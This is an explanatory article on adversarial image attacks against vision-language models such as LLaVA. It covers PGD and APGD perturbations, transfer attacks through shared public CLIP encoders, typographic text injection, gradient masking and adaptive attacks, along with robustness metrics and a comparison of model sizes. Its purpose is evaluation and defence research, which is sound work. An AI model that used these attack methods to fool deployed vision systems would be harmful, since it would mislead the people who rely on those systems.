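# Model size, trained modules, capability and the adversarial robustness of vision-language models

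## What is a vision-language model, and how can an image attack it?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and produces text. For example, it can answer a question about how many buses are in a photograph of a street, or write a caption for the photograph. Chat assistants that accept pictures are vision-language models, as are many systems that extract information from scanned documents. Like the image classifiers that came before them, these models can be fooled by very small changes to an image's pixels. An attacker who computes a suitable pattern of changes can make the model give a wrong answer, and sometimes an answer the attacker chose. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and a model's ability to keep working on such images its adversarial robustness.

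### One image, three parts

Much of the research uses LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues built by joining an existing image model to an existing language model (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Their revised version, LLaVA-1.5 (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), has the same three parts as most later open models.

LLaVA-1.5 takes in a picture as 336 × 336 pixels. Its vision encoder divides the picture into a 24 × 24 grid of squares, each 14 × 14 pixels, and turns each square into a feature vector, a list of 1,024 numbers that describes the square in the context of the rest of the picture. The encoder is CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Many newer models use a close relative, SigLIP. The connector, a small two-layer network, then converts each feature vector into a list of 4,096 numbers, the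 length of the vectors that represent words inside the language model. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the language model is Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters. It receives 576 visual tokens (*How Vision Becomes Language*, 2026) together with the vectors of the question, processes both the same way, and produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, write the whole chain in one line, given here in slightly simpler notation:

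answer = LM([F(V(x)); embed(p)])

Here x is the image, V the vision encoder, F the connector, p the text prompt and LM the language model. The semicolon joins two sequences end to end. The language model receives the image only through V and then F, so when V produces misleading features, the language model has no other view of the image to check them against.

### What "model size" measures

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are in the language model. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer design for the LLaVA-1.5 connector, which works out to about 21 million parameters (1,024 × 4,096 plus 4,096 × 4,096). Vicuna, the language model, has more than three hundred times as many.

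Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the 4B, 12B and 27B models share one vision encoder of 417 million parameters. In the Qwen3-VL family, the encoder grows only slightly, from 300 million parameters in the 2B and 4B models to 400 million in the larger ones, which go up to 235 billion (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The size gap between encoder and language model is largest in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), where Lee, O'Neill and colleagues used a 50-million-parameter connector to attach a 417-million-parameter encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion parameters. The table adds two models, with counts from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and, for Qwen3-VL-8B, from *VITAL* (2026), a paper on medical images.

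| Model | Vision encoder | Language model | Encoder's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 417M | 3.9B | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 576M | 7.6B | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 417M | 11.8B | 3.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 550M | 30.7B | 1.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 417M | 27.0B | 1.5% |
| GLM-5.2 with added vision | 417M | 743B | 0.06% |

The shares are approximate because papers draw the boundaries between parts in different places (the 576 million for Qwen3-VL-8B is well above the nominal size of its encoder), but the pattern is still clear. Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B use the same encoder with different language models, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of a larger encoder.

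Qwen3-VL-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for any one token, so it has both a total size and an active size. The 12B version of Gemma 4 has no separate image encoder. Instead, a single matrix of 35 million parameters feeds raw squares of the image to the language model.

### Frozen and trained modules

During training, a program repeatedly computes whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the model's error, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction. A frozen module still takes part in every computation, but its parameters stay fixed during training.

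LLaVA's training has two stages. In the first, the encoder and the language model stay frozen while the connector learns to turn image features into vectors that the language model can use. This stage used 595,000 image-caption pairs for the original model and 558,000 for LLaVA-1.5. The second stage, instruction tuning, keeps the encoder frozen and updates the connector and the language model together on questions and conversations about images. It used 158,000 examples for the original model and 665,000 for LLaVA-1.5. On eight A100 graphics processors, LLaVA-1.5's first stage took about 6 hours and its second about 20.

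The first stage seems to contribute fairly little. Gröger and colleagues varied the amount of data in it, using a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, and found that 10 to 20% of the 558,000 pairs brought most of the benefit. They conclude that the stage produces only a coarse alignment, which instruction tuning then refines. Karamcheti and colleagues skipped the first stage and found that overall benchmark performance improved, while training cost fell by 20 to 25%.

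When the same team also tried unfreezing the encoder, performance on ordinary images fell markedly, especially on tasks that require locating objects. Other developers have chosen to train the encoder. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL went through a stage that updates all three parts after the encoder's own pretraining. Two models of the same size can therefore have very different training histories.

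For this reason, the number of trained parameters has to be distinguished from the total. The first stage of LLaVA-1.5 trains about 0.3% of the 7B model, and the second trains well over 90%. Lee and colleagues trained 50 million parameters in a system of 743 billion, or 0.007%. A popular technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. *OliveGemma* (2026), a food-recognition model, has 3.03 billion parameters, of which its developers count 23.8 million as trainable. A paper that reports training "the language model" may therefore mean all the weights or only a LoRA supplement of under one percent.

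Freezing a module's weights does not by itself protect the model. An attacker changes the image rather than the weights, and can compute how each pixel affects the answer through both frozen and trained modules.

### How an attack works

During training, the error that the program reduces is the loss. For a vision-language model it is the sum, over the tokens of the correct answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each. High probability on the right words means low loss. Training holds the pictures fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, state the attack in this form:

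δ* = arg max L(θ; x + δ, p, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, x the image, p the prompt, y the correct answer and δ the change to the image. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change.

A common budget is 8/255. Digital images store each pixel as three values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, so this budget lets each value shift by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey value of 128 could become anything from 120 to 136. A careful viewer might see a faint grain in a clear blue sky, but most people would notice nothing over leaves or fabric. The attacker's advantage comes from adjusting many values together, and an image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 of them.

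To find a good δ, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD) or a refinement of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that works from gradients alone. One step is:

new x = Π(x + α · sign(∇L))

The gradient ∇L holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. Suppose one value in the original picture is 120, the budget ε is 8 levels and the step size α is 2. The gradient for that value is −0.003, so lowering the value raises the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and lowers the value by 2, to 118. It moves every other value in the picture by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, then computes a fresh gradient and repeats. If the sign for our example value stays negative, the value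 reaches 112, the edge of the budget, after four steps. A fifth step would lower it to 110, but the projection Π returns it to 112. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

### Measuring the damage

Two scores recur in this literature. CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh proposed in *CIDEr* (2014), grades a caption by its similarity to captions that several people, often five, wrote for the same image. It looks at runs of one to four words. Runs that turn up in the captions of many images, such as "a man in", count for little, and distinctive ones such as "yellow fire hydrant" count for a lot. In the version that *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) spells out, all four lengths carry equal weight:

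CIDEr(c) = the average, over run lengths n = 1 to 4 and over the human captions s, of cos(gₙ(c), gₙ(s))

where gₙ(c) lists the weighted counts of n-word runs in caption c, and the cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they share nothing. Papers rescale the result, so CIDEr is not a percentage, and good models exceed 100 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

The other score, question-answering accuracy, is the share of questions the model gets right. VQAv2 is a large set of questions about COCO photographs. Ten people answered each question, and a model gets full marks for an answer that at least three of them gave.

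Malik and colleagues measured both scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with its usual CLIP encoder, on 500 images from each data set. A 100-step attack at 8/255 lowered CIDEr on COCO from 121.3 to 6.3 and accuracy on VQAv2 from 75.5% to 26.3%. A more thorough attack, also at 8/255, lowered CIDEr to 1.6 and accuracy to zero, so a robust score means little unless the reader knows how strong the attack was.

### Goals, access and other kinds of alteration

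The attack above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the answer and minimises the loss for that text. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model BLIP-2 correctly captions a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado. After a perturbation aimed at a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche 911, BLIP-2 captions the picture as a pencil drawing of a sports car. Malik and colleagues tested targeted attacks on an undefended LLaVA with full access to the model. They ran 10,000 steps on each of 25 images, with three target captions per image, and found success rates close to 100%.

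In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. Anyone can mount one on an open model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can estimate a gradient by submitting many slightly different copies of an image and comparing the replies. A transfer attacker doesn't need to estimate the target's gradient, because they build the adversarial image on a surrogate model and reuse it on the target. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) adopts a strict version in which the attacker never queries the target. Zhao and colleagues built images on CLIP and BLIP that fooled LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and other models, and they note that success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the target are. This is a problem for the LLaVA recipe,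 because its image encoder is a public CLIP model that training leaves unchanged, so an attacker can download an exact copy.

Common corruptions, such as blur, noise or bad lighting, involve no attacker. Lee and colleagues added noise to test images and altered their brightness and saturation, with GLM-5.3 as the language model. Moderate changes caused no clear loss of accuracy, but extreme ones, such as a twelvefold increase in brightness, lowered it by 17 points. A corruption is just one of the many ways an image can degrade, whereas an attack searches for the most damaging change within its allowed limits, so good results on corruptions do not carry over to attacks.

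Another kind of attack places misleading text in the picture, such as a false label or an instruction. For example, an attacker might stick a note reading "toy" to a real pistol. This works because the model can read text in images. The attacker needs no gradient and can ignore any pixel budget, since the text is meant to be visible.

### Training against attacks

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training. Mądry and colleagues expressed adversarial training as a min-max problem, which for a vision-language model becomes:

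min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ]

E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack described earlier, run against the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each update changes the model and leaves the existing adversarial images outdated, so the program has to make new ones. Malik and colleagues used three PGD steps per image at ε = 4/255 when they trained LLaVA this way, which means roughly four passes through the model for every one in normal training.

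The outer minimization can cover just some of the parameters. A developer can train only the vision encoder against attacks to make it robust, or freeze the encoder and train the connector and the language model. Experiments are needed to determine which choice works better.

### Size, trained modules and capability

Work on image classifiers suggests that more parameters make a vision-language model harder to attack. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, because it has to draw a more complicated boundary between classes. However, their networks had gone through adversarial training, and the added capacity was in the part that processes the image. In larger vision-language models, the billions of extra parameters are usually in the language model.

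Training more of the modules might make the model more robust to attack. A frozen encoder keeps any weaknesses it had when it was released. Training it with the other modules would at least make it differ from the public copy, and might let the three parts adjust to one another's errors.

The last question is about capability, which here means performance on ordinary benchmarks with unaltered inputs. A model that identifies objects more reliably might tolerate larger changes to an image before it makes a mistake. It can also draw on knowledge that changing the pixels cannot remove. Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about images where guessing would score 12%. It scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. An attack that only erased the image's content would therefore leave most of the model's score intact.

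## How should the robustness of two models be compared?

Two vision-language models of different sizes nearly always differ in other ways too, and any of those differences can affect how well they withstand an attack. The result of a comparison also depends on how strong the attack is, which model the attacker used to create it, and how the researchers turn the scores into a measure of robustness.

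### What changes along with size

The most important difference between two models is the vision encoder, because every image attack passes through it. *REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two closed models and 24 open ones, which use six different encoders. Even InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B and its successor, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, use different encoders (EVA-CLIP ViT-G and CLIP ViT-L, respectively), although both have a language model of about 7 billion parameters.

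Larger models often take in larger images. Going from 224 × 224 to 336 × 336 pixels gives the attacker more than twice as many values to adjust, but it also gives the language model 576 visual tokens instead of 256. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models with Architecture and Prompt Design* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) used Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, with a budget of 8/255. For models with a CLIP encoder, the CIDEr score on COCO under attack rose from 6.3 to 12.5 with the larger input. For models with a SigLIP encoder, the score was almost unchanged, going from 7.3 at 224 pixels to 6.9 at 384.

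Training data can be harder to separate from size. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA two very large encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, adversarially trained on web-scale data. Under a strong attack at 8/255, these models scored 43.9 and 47.1 on COCO. The best baseline, whose smaller ViT-L encoder was briefly adversarially trained on ImageNet, scored 18.0. The larger encoders also had far more adversarial training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether size or training helped. In their 2026 paper, Malik and colleagues added a web-scale robust encoder of the same ViT-L size as the baselines, and retrained the baselines to take 336 × 336 pixel images. The new encoder still beat them easily, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

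Less obviously, differences in instruction tuning and answer format can make a comparison of points lost misleading. Bhagwatkar's team compared five language models of 7 billion parameters, all with the same encoder. The base version of Llama 2 scored 76.7% on VQAv2, about as well as the best of the others, but its CIDEr on unaltered COCO images was only 7.0 because it wrote far too much. The chat version's CIDEr was 68.3 and Mistral's was 109.2. APGD lowered the base Llama 2's CIDEr by 5.8 points and Mistral's by 80.8. Judged by points lost, the base Llama 2 would be a far more robust captioner than Mistral, but it had only 7.0 points to lose.

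The type of question also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that some models did over 20% better on multiple-choice questions than on true-or-false ones. Guessing gives 25% on a question with four options and 50% on one with two. To measure how sensitive models are to question type, the team therefore rescaled the raw score S to (S − 25)/75 for multiple-choice questions and (S − 50)/50 for true-or-false ones. A raw score of 62.5% becomes 50% for multiple-choice questions and 25% for true-or-false ones.

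### Finished models and ablations

A company choosing between two finished models can find out which is harder to break by attacking both, but this comparison does not explain the difference. To learn whether the larger language model was responsible, researchers have to run an ablation, in which they build two models that differ only in the language model, with the same images, questions, encoder and training schedule.

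Bhagwatkar and colleagues could run ablations with little compute because Karamcheti and colleagues had already trained and released a set of models for this kind of comparison. One pair combines the same CLIP encoder with the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna. Such a pair is much better evidence about the effect of size than two products from different companies. But a training schedule that suits a 7B language model may suit a 13B one less well, and the result may not carry over to other recipes. Each setting also had only one trained model, so nobody knows how much the scores would change if the same recipe were run with a different random seed.

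Outsiders can't retrain the largest models, so their only evidence comes from comparing finished ones. The best they can do is choose pairs that share as much as possible and list the remaining differences.

### A small factorial experiment

Separate ablations can miss effects that depend on each other. Suppose that training the encoder helps when the language model is small and does harm when it is large. An ablation that uses only the small language model would find a benefit and stop there. A factorial experiment avoids this by training every combination. A small one for the questions here could have three factors with two levels each:

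| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | ViT-L | ViT-H from the same family, with the same pretraining data |
| Language model | 7B | 13B from the same family |
| Modules trained in the second stage | connector and language model | all three parts |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Training each combination three times with different random seeds produces 24 models. The researchers keep input resolution, training data, prompts and answer format fixed, and compute a new attack against each model.

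The effect of language-model size is then

mean robust score of the twelve 13B models − mean robust score of the twelve 7B models

and the effects of the other two factors come from the same 24 models, divided differently. To see whether two factors interact, one computes the size effect separately for models with a frozen encoder and models with a trained encoder, and subtracts one from the other.

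Training more models on each side of a comparison makes smaller effects detectable. Suppose the robust score has a standard deviation of 2 points across random seeds. If an ablation compares one model with one other, the difference has a standard error of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, so a difference under about 5.5 points could easily be due to chance. With twelve models on each side, the standard error falls to 2 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or 0.8 points, and an effect of 2 points can be detected. The interaction has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it must be larger to be detected.

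The training time is considerable but not unreasonable. The 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 took about 26 hours to train on eight A100 GPUs, and the 7B version took about half as long, so twelve runs of each would take about 20 days on the same hardware. Runs with the larger encoder, or with all three parts trained, would take longer.

### How attack strength can change the conclusion

Bhagwatkar's team also tested a defence that takes almost no effort. They added a sentence before the usual captioning request, warning LLaVA-7B that the image could be adversarially perturbed. Under APGD at 8/255, the CIDEr score on COCO rose from 12.5 to 91.5, compared with 119.0 for unaltered images and no warning. Taken at face value, a gain this large would suggest that adversarial training isn't worth the expense.

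Two further results from the same paper make the defence look much weaker. Replacing the warning with a string of random characters gave a score of 94.6, so the model's understanding of the warning was not what helped. In both tests, APGD had tuned the image to mislead the model under the ordinary prompt, but the model then received a different prompt. When APGD instead tuned the image using the prompt the model would receive, the score fell to 26.6 with the warning and 28.2 with the random string.

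| Text added to the prompt | Attack made without the added text | Attack made with the added text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The image could be perturbed | 91.5 | 26.6 |
| The image is perturbed | 54.1 | 14.6 |
| Random characters | 94.6 | 28.2 |

On VQAv2, the warning no longer helped the 7B model once the attacker knew about it. Accuracy was 26.1% with the warning and 26.7% without. The 13B model scored 30.4% with the warning, below its baseline of 33.6%, which is given elsewhere in the paper. The table for this test makes the warning appear to help the 13B model because it repeats the 7B baseline in the 13B rows.

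In June 2026 Malik and colleagues retested the warnings and the random text with a stronger attack, APGD-Ensemble. It runs APGD against several of the captions or answers that people gave for each image. It then repeats the attack, with more precise arithmetic, on the images where the model has not yet failed. Under this attack the added text helped models with a robust encoder somewhat, but helped models without one only marginally.

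Malik's team attributes the different outcome to the weakness of a single APGD attack. That is probably part of the reason, but the table above suggests that using the right prompt in the attack matters at least as much, since ordinary APGD removed most of the gain when it was run with that prompt.

Using several reference answers matters because an attack on only one can lower that answer's probability and still leave the model correct. Suppose the question is what a cat is sitting on, and people answered both "sofa" and "couch". An attack that only lowers the probability of "sofa" may push the model to answer "couch", which still gets full marks.

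A stronger attack can also separate two models that looked equal under a weaker one. Malik's team tested LLaVA with two robust encoders, FARE (the ViT-L baseline that scored 18.0 above) and AdvXL-H (the ViT-H encoder). Average question-answering accuracy under single APGD at 8/255 was 25.9% with FARE and 25.8% with AdvXL-H, but under APGD-Ensemble it fell to 14.2% with FARE and 21.3% with AdvXL-H.

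### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient that PGD follows is zero or misleading, so the attack fails even though damaging images exist nearby. For example, a system might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can get around this by computing gradients as though the rounding were absent.

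Numerical precision can also cause masking. Half-precision arithmetic, which makes large models faster to run, rounds values much smaller than about 0.00000006 to zero, and a very confident model can produce gradients that small. This is one reason to repeat an attack in single precision, as APGD-Ensemble does. If a larger model is more confident, it could withstand a half-precision attack because its gradients are rounded to zero, rather than because of how it processes images.

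In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. They also gave several signs that an attack is probably at fault, such as many steps doing less damage than one, a white-box attack doing worse than a black-box attack, or the model's accuracy staying above zero however large the budget.

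An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though most of the original papers had included an adaptive attack of their own. The quality of such a test depends on the effort put into it, and the people who invented a defence have little reason to try very hard to break it.

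Malik and colleagues give a useful example. They added random noise to each image before an ordinary LLaVA model processed it. Noise disturbs the attacker's careful pattern more than it disturbs the picture. The similarity between the features of an attacked image and those of the original rose from 0.53 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 means that they point the same way. The team then gave the attacker knowledge of the noise, by averaging the loss over many noisy copies:

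δ* = arg max E[ L(θ; x + δ + η, p, y) ], over all δ within the budget

where η is the random noise and E the average over it. The defence still raised scores from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. Even so, the team writes that the gains do not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and recommends the noise only as a practical black-box defence.

It makes sense to compare two models by running several attacks on each and counting an image as safe only if the model withstands all of them. One should also add attack steps until the scores stop falling, because a fixed number may be enough for one model and too few for the other.

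### The surrogate problem

Many benchmarks build one set of adversarial images on a surrogate model and test all the other models on it, which is less work than attacking each model separately. Zhang and colleagues did this in REVAL, using PGD on the image encoder of InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XL. That encoder is EVA-CLIP ViT-G, which many of the other models also use.

| Model | Encoder | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Drop |
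|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 71.4 | 30.3 | 41.1 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 67.5 | 34.4 | 33.1 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 64.9 | 31.8 | 33.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 58.5 | 56.6 | 1.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B | CLIP ViT-L | 79.1 | 76.6 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP ViT-L | 51.3 | 49.6 | 1.7 |
| Emu2-Chat | EVA-02-CLIP-E | 63.6 | 61.9 | 1.7 |
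| GPT-4o | not public | 75.7 | 73.5 | 2.2 |

Most models that share the surrogate's encoder fell to around 30%, in some cases below chance. Models with other encoders mostly lost 2 to 5 points. The two InternLM models are the same size, but the one with the surrogate's encoder lost sixteen times as much as the other. Someone who instead compared Emu2-Chat, which has a language model of 33 billion parameters, with InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B could easily conclude, mistakenly, that size protects a model.

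LLaVA's small drop on REVAL is just as misleading. Its accuracy on VQAv2 fell to zero when Malik's team attacked it directly, so the REVAL result shows only that this set of images was poorly matched to LLaVA.

MiniGPT-v2 is an exception, losing only 1.8 points even though it has the same type of encoder as the surrogate. One possible reason is that it takes larger images, so resizing disrupts the attacker's perturbation, but REVAL doesn't test this. Sharing an encoder evidently makes a transfer attack much more likely to work but doesn't guarantee it.

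The best way to compare robustness is to attack every model directly. Where that is impossible, as with GPT-4o, researchers can use several surrogates with different encoders and report the results for each. A ranking that stays the same across all the surrogates is more reliable than one that depends on a single surrogate.

### Measures of robustness

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about images and gets 60 right. After an attack, 20 of those 60 answers become wrong and 5 wrong answers become right, so the model gets 45 right. Another 10 answers change from one wrong answer to another. Given only the questions, without the images, the model gets 30 right. These numbers are enough to calculate all the common measures.

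| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | right answers on unaltered images | 60% |
| Robust score | right answers on attacked images | 45% |
| Absolute drop | clean score − robust score | 15 points |
| Relative drop | absolute drop ÷ clean score | 25% |
| Attack success rate (untargeted) | right answers that become wrong ÷ right answers before the attack | 33% |
| Flip rate | answers that change ÷ all answers | 35% |
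| Visual gain | clean score − score without images | 30 points |
| Relative corruption error | absolute drop ÷ visual gain | 50% |

The last two measures come from *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a study of common corruptions, but they work equally well for attacks. Visual gain is the part of a model's score that depends on the image, and relative corruption error is the share of that gain that an alteration destroys. If the relative corruption error is 100%, the model would have done just as well without the image, and if it is higher, the model would have done better without it.

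Papers define some of these terms differently. Saxena and colleagues count a flip only when a right answer becomes wrong, which would give 20 flips in the example instead of 35. For a targeted attack, the success rate is the share of images on which the model gives the answer the attacker chose. A model can appear robust on that measure even if it answers every question wrong, as long as its answers differ from the attacker's.

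The robust score is the measure that matters to someone who relies on the model. But it mixes resistance to attack with general ability, because a model with a higher clean score can lose more under attack and still have the higher robust score. The absolute drop removes this advantage but favours weak models, as the Llama 2 captions showed. Dividing the drop by the clean score helps a little, but it still treats every right answer as though it depended on the image, including those the model would have got right from the question alone.

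All of these measures become unreliable near zero. Bhagwatkar's team compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. On COCO, the model with CLIP scored 94.2 under FGSM and the one with DINOv2 scored 81.8. Under APGD, a stronger attack, they scored 6.3 and 2.1. The gap shrank from 12 points to 4, and the team concluded that CLIP's advantage diminishes under stronger attacks. But its relative advantage grew, from a score 15% higher than DINOv2's to one three times as high. Neither change matters much in practice, because captions that score 6 are almost as useless as captions that score 2.

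### Effective robustness

More accurate models tend to do better on altered images simply because they do better on all images. Taori, Dave and colleagues proposed a way to allow for this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions, including new photographs from different sources. For each condition, they fitted a curve β through the results of ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the standard test. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it lies above the curve:

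ρ(f) = accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the standard images)

The curve is close to a straight line if each accuracy p is first converted to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In an invented example, the alteration lowers the logit of every ordinary model by 0.8. A model with 80% accuracy on standard images then scores 64% on altered ones, and a model with 90% scores 80%. The second model has a higher robust score and a smaller drop, 10 points against 16. But both models lie exactly on the curve, so neither has any effective robustness, and the second does better on altered images only because it is better at recognising images in general.

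Taori and colleagues also defined relative robustness, the raw gain in accuracy on the new images from changing a model. They argued that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness. Most of the methods they examined gave no effective robustness to natural changes in the data. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data sets. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found near-linear relationships for many more data sets, though the relationship was weak in some cases.

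More capable vision-language models score higher on everything, including altered images, so they should count as more robust only if they also lie above the curve. Fitting the curve takes many models, and ten models from three families are closer to three independent observations than to ten. The method also needs robust scores to vary with clean scores, but strong white-box attacks bring nearly all ordinary models close to zero, whatever their clean score. The curve is then flat, and effective robustness is almost the same as the robust score.

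### A worked example: Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B

Saxena and colleagues measured how much models suffer from 133 kinds and strengths of image alteration, none of which involved an attacker. One of their tests was MMMU-Pro, the set of university-level questions about images. These are the results for two models from the same family, with the figures for the alteration that hurt each model most:

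| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 31.5% | 40.7% |
| Score without images | 24.4% | 23.7% |
| Score under the worst alteration | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| Absolute drop | 7.4 points | 14.5 points |
| Relative drop | 23% | 36% |
| Visual gain | 7.1 points | 17.0 points |
| Relative corruption error | 104% | 85% |

The larger model loses about twice as many points as the smaller one and a larger share of its clean score, so it is less robust by either measure. But it still scores higher after the alteration, and it keeps 15% of the points that images add to its score, while the smaller model keeps none. The two models score about the same without images, so the larger model's whole advantage on this test comes from gaining more from the images, and its score can therefore fall further when they are altered.

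Averages over all 133 alterations show the same disagreement. The mean relative corruption error is 12.1% for the 30B model and −6.8% for the 4B model, whose score rose by about half a point on average, so this measure favours the smaller model. Saxena and colleagues also report mean corruption error, which compares a model's total number of mistakes with a reference model's, so lower is better. It is 89.0 for the 30B model and 98.9 for the 4B model, which favours the larger one.

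All this assumes that the differences are real. The paper gives the number of questions as 532. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives about 2 points for each clean score and a 95% margin of about ±4 points. The difference of 9.2 points between the clean scores has a margin of roughly ±6, so the larger model is very likely better on unaltered images. The difference of 2.1 points under the worst alteration has a margin of about ±5, so either model could be ahead. (These margins treat the two sets of answers as independent. Comparing the models question by question would usually narrow them.)

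The true number of questions may be smaller than 532, because no whole number of right answers out of 532 gives 31.5% (167 gives 31.4% and 168 gives 31.6%). All nine clean scores in the paper's table fit a total of 324, which would make the margins of error about 28% wider. With 324 questions, the images would have added 23 right answers to the smaller model's score and the worst alteration would have removed 24, so a loss of 104% is only one question more than a loss of 100%.

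Choosing the worst of 133 results adds a further bias. Each result includes some random noise, and the largest drop is likely to be one that noise made larger, so it probably overstates the true drop. The paper's figures also disagree slightly. An appendix gives the 30B model's worst drop as 13.9 points, which would make its relative corruption error 82%.

Even with perfect measurements, comparing these two models would provide little evidence about the effect of size. The 30B model is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 4B model uses, and the two models have different vision encoders.

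### A checklist for comparing two models

- List every difference between the models, including encoder, input resolution, training data, instruction tuning and answer format. Give total and active parameters separately.
- Attack each model directly if possible. If the images come from a surrogate, check which models share its encoder.
- Use more than one attack, with several reference answers, and add steps until the scores stop falling. If there is a defence, including a change to the prompt, make sure the attacker knows about it.
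- Report the clean score, the robust score and the score without images. Readers can work out the drops, visual gain and relative corruption error from these three.
- Publish the number of questions, and the number of answers that changed in each direction.
- Before crediting a change in design, train each version more than once.
- Before crediting capability, check whether the model does better than its clean score predicts.

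## Does a larger language model resist adversarial images better?

Most of the parameters in a large vision-language model belong to its language model. If those parameters protected against adversarial images, choosing the larger version of a model would be an easy defence. In the best test so far, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2024) attacked two models that differ only in the size of the language model. Under the strongest attack, each model outperformed the other on three of the six data sets.

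### Vicuna at 7B and 13B

Both models come from the Prismatic set that Karamcheti's team released, and both use the same CLIP ViT-L encoder with 336-pixel input. The researchers tested them on the same 1,000 random examples from each data set. COCO and Flickr30k test captioning, and the other four test question answering. OK-VQA's questions need outside knowledge, TextVQA's are about writing in the picture, and VizWiz's were asked by blind people about their own photographs. The attacks were white-box and untargeted, with 100 steps each for PGD and APGD. The table gives the scores at 8/255, with the 7B model first in each cell.

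| Data set | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 119.0 / 123.7 | 95.6 / 106.4 | 22.8 / 14.6 | 12.5 / 7.0 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 77.2 / 77.6 | 63.1 / 64.9 | 13.9 / 9.0 | 7.2 / 4.4 |
| VQAv2 (%) | 70.0 / 75.4 | 57.2 / 62.5 | 27.1 / 34.5 | 26.7 / 33.6 |
| OK-VQA (%) | 59.2 / 62.9 | 48.2 / 50.9 | 20.5 / 15.7 | 15.7 / 23.1 |
| TextVQA (%) | 36.7 / 40.0 | 24.0 / 26.3 | 10.1 / 9.1 | 8.1 / 10.5 |
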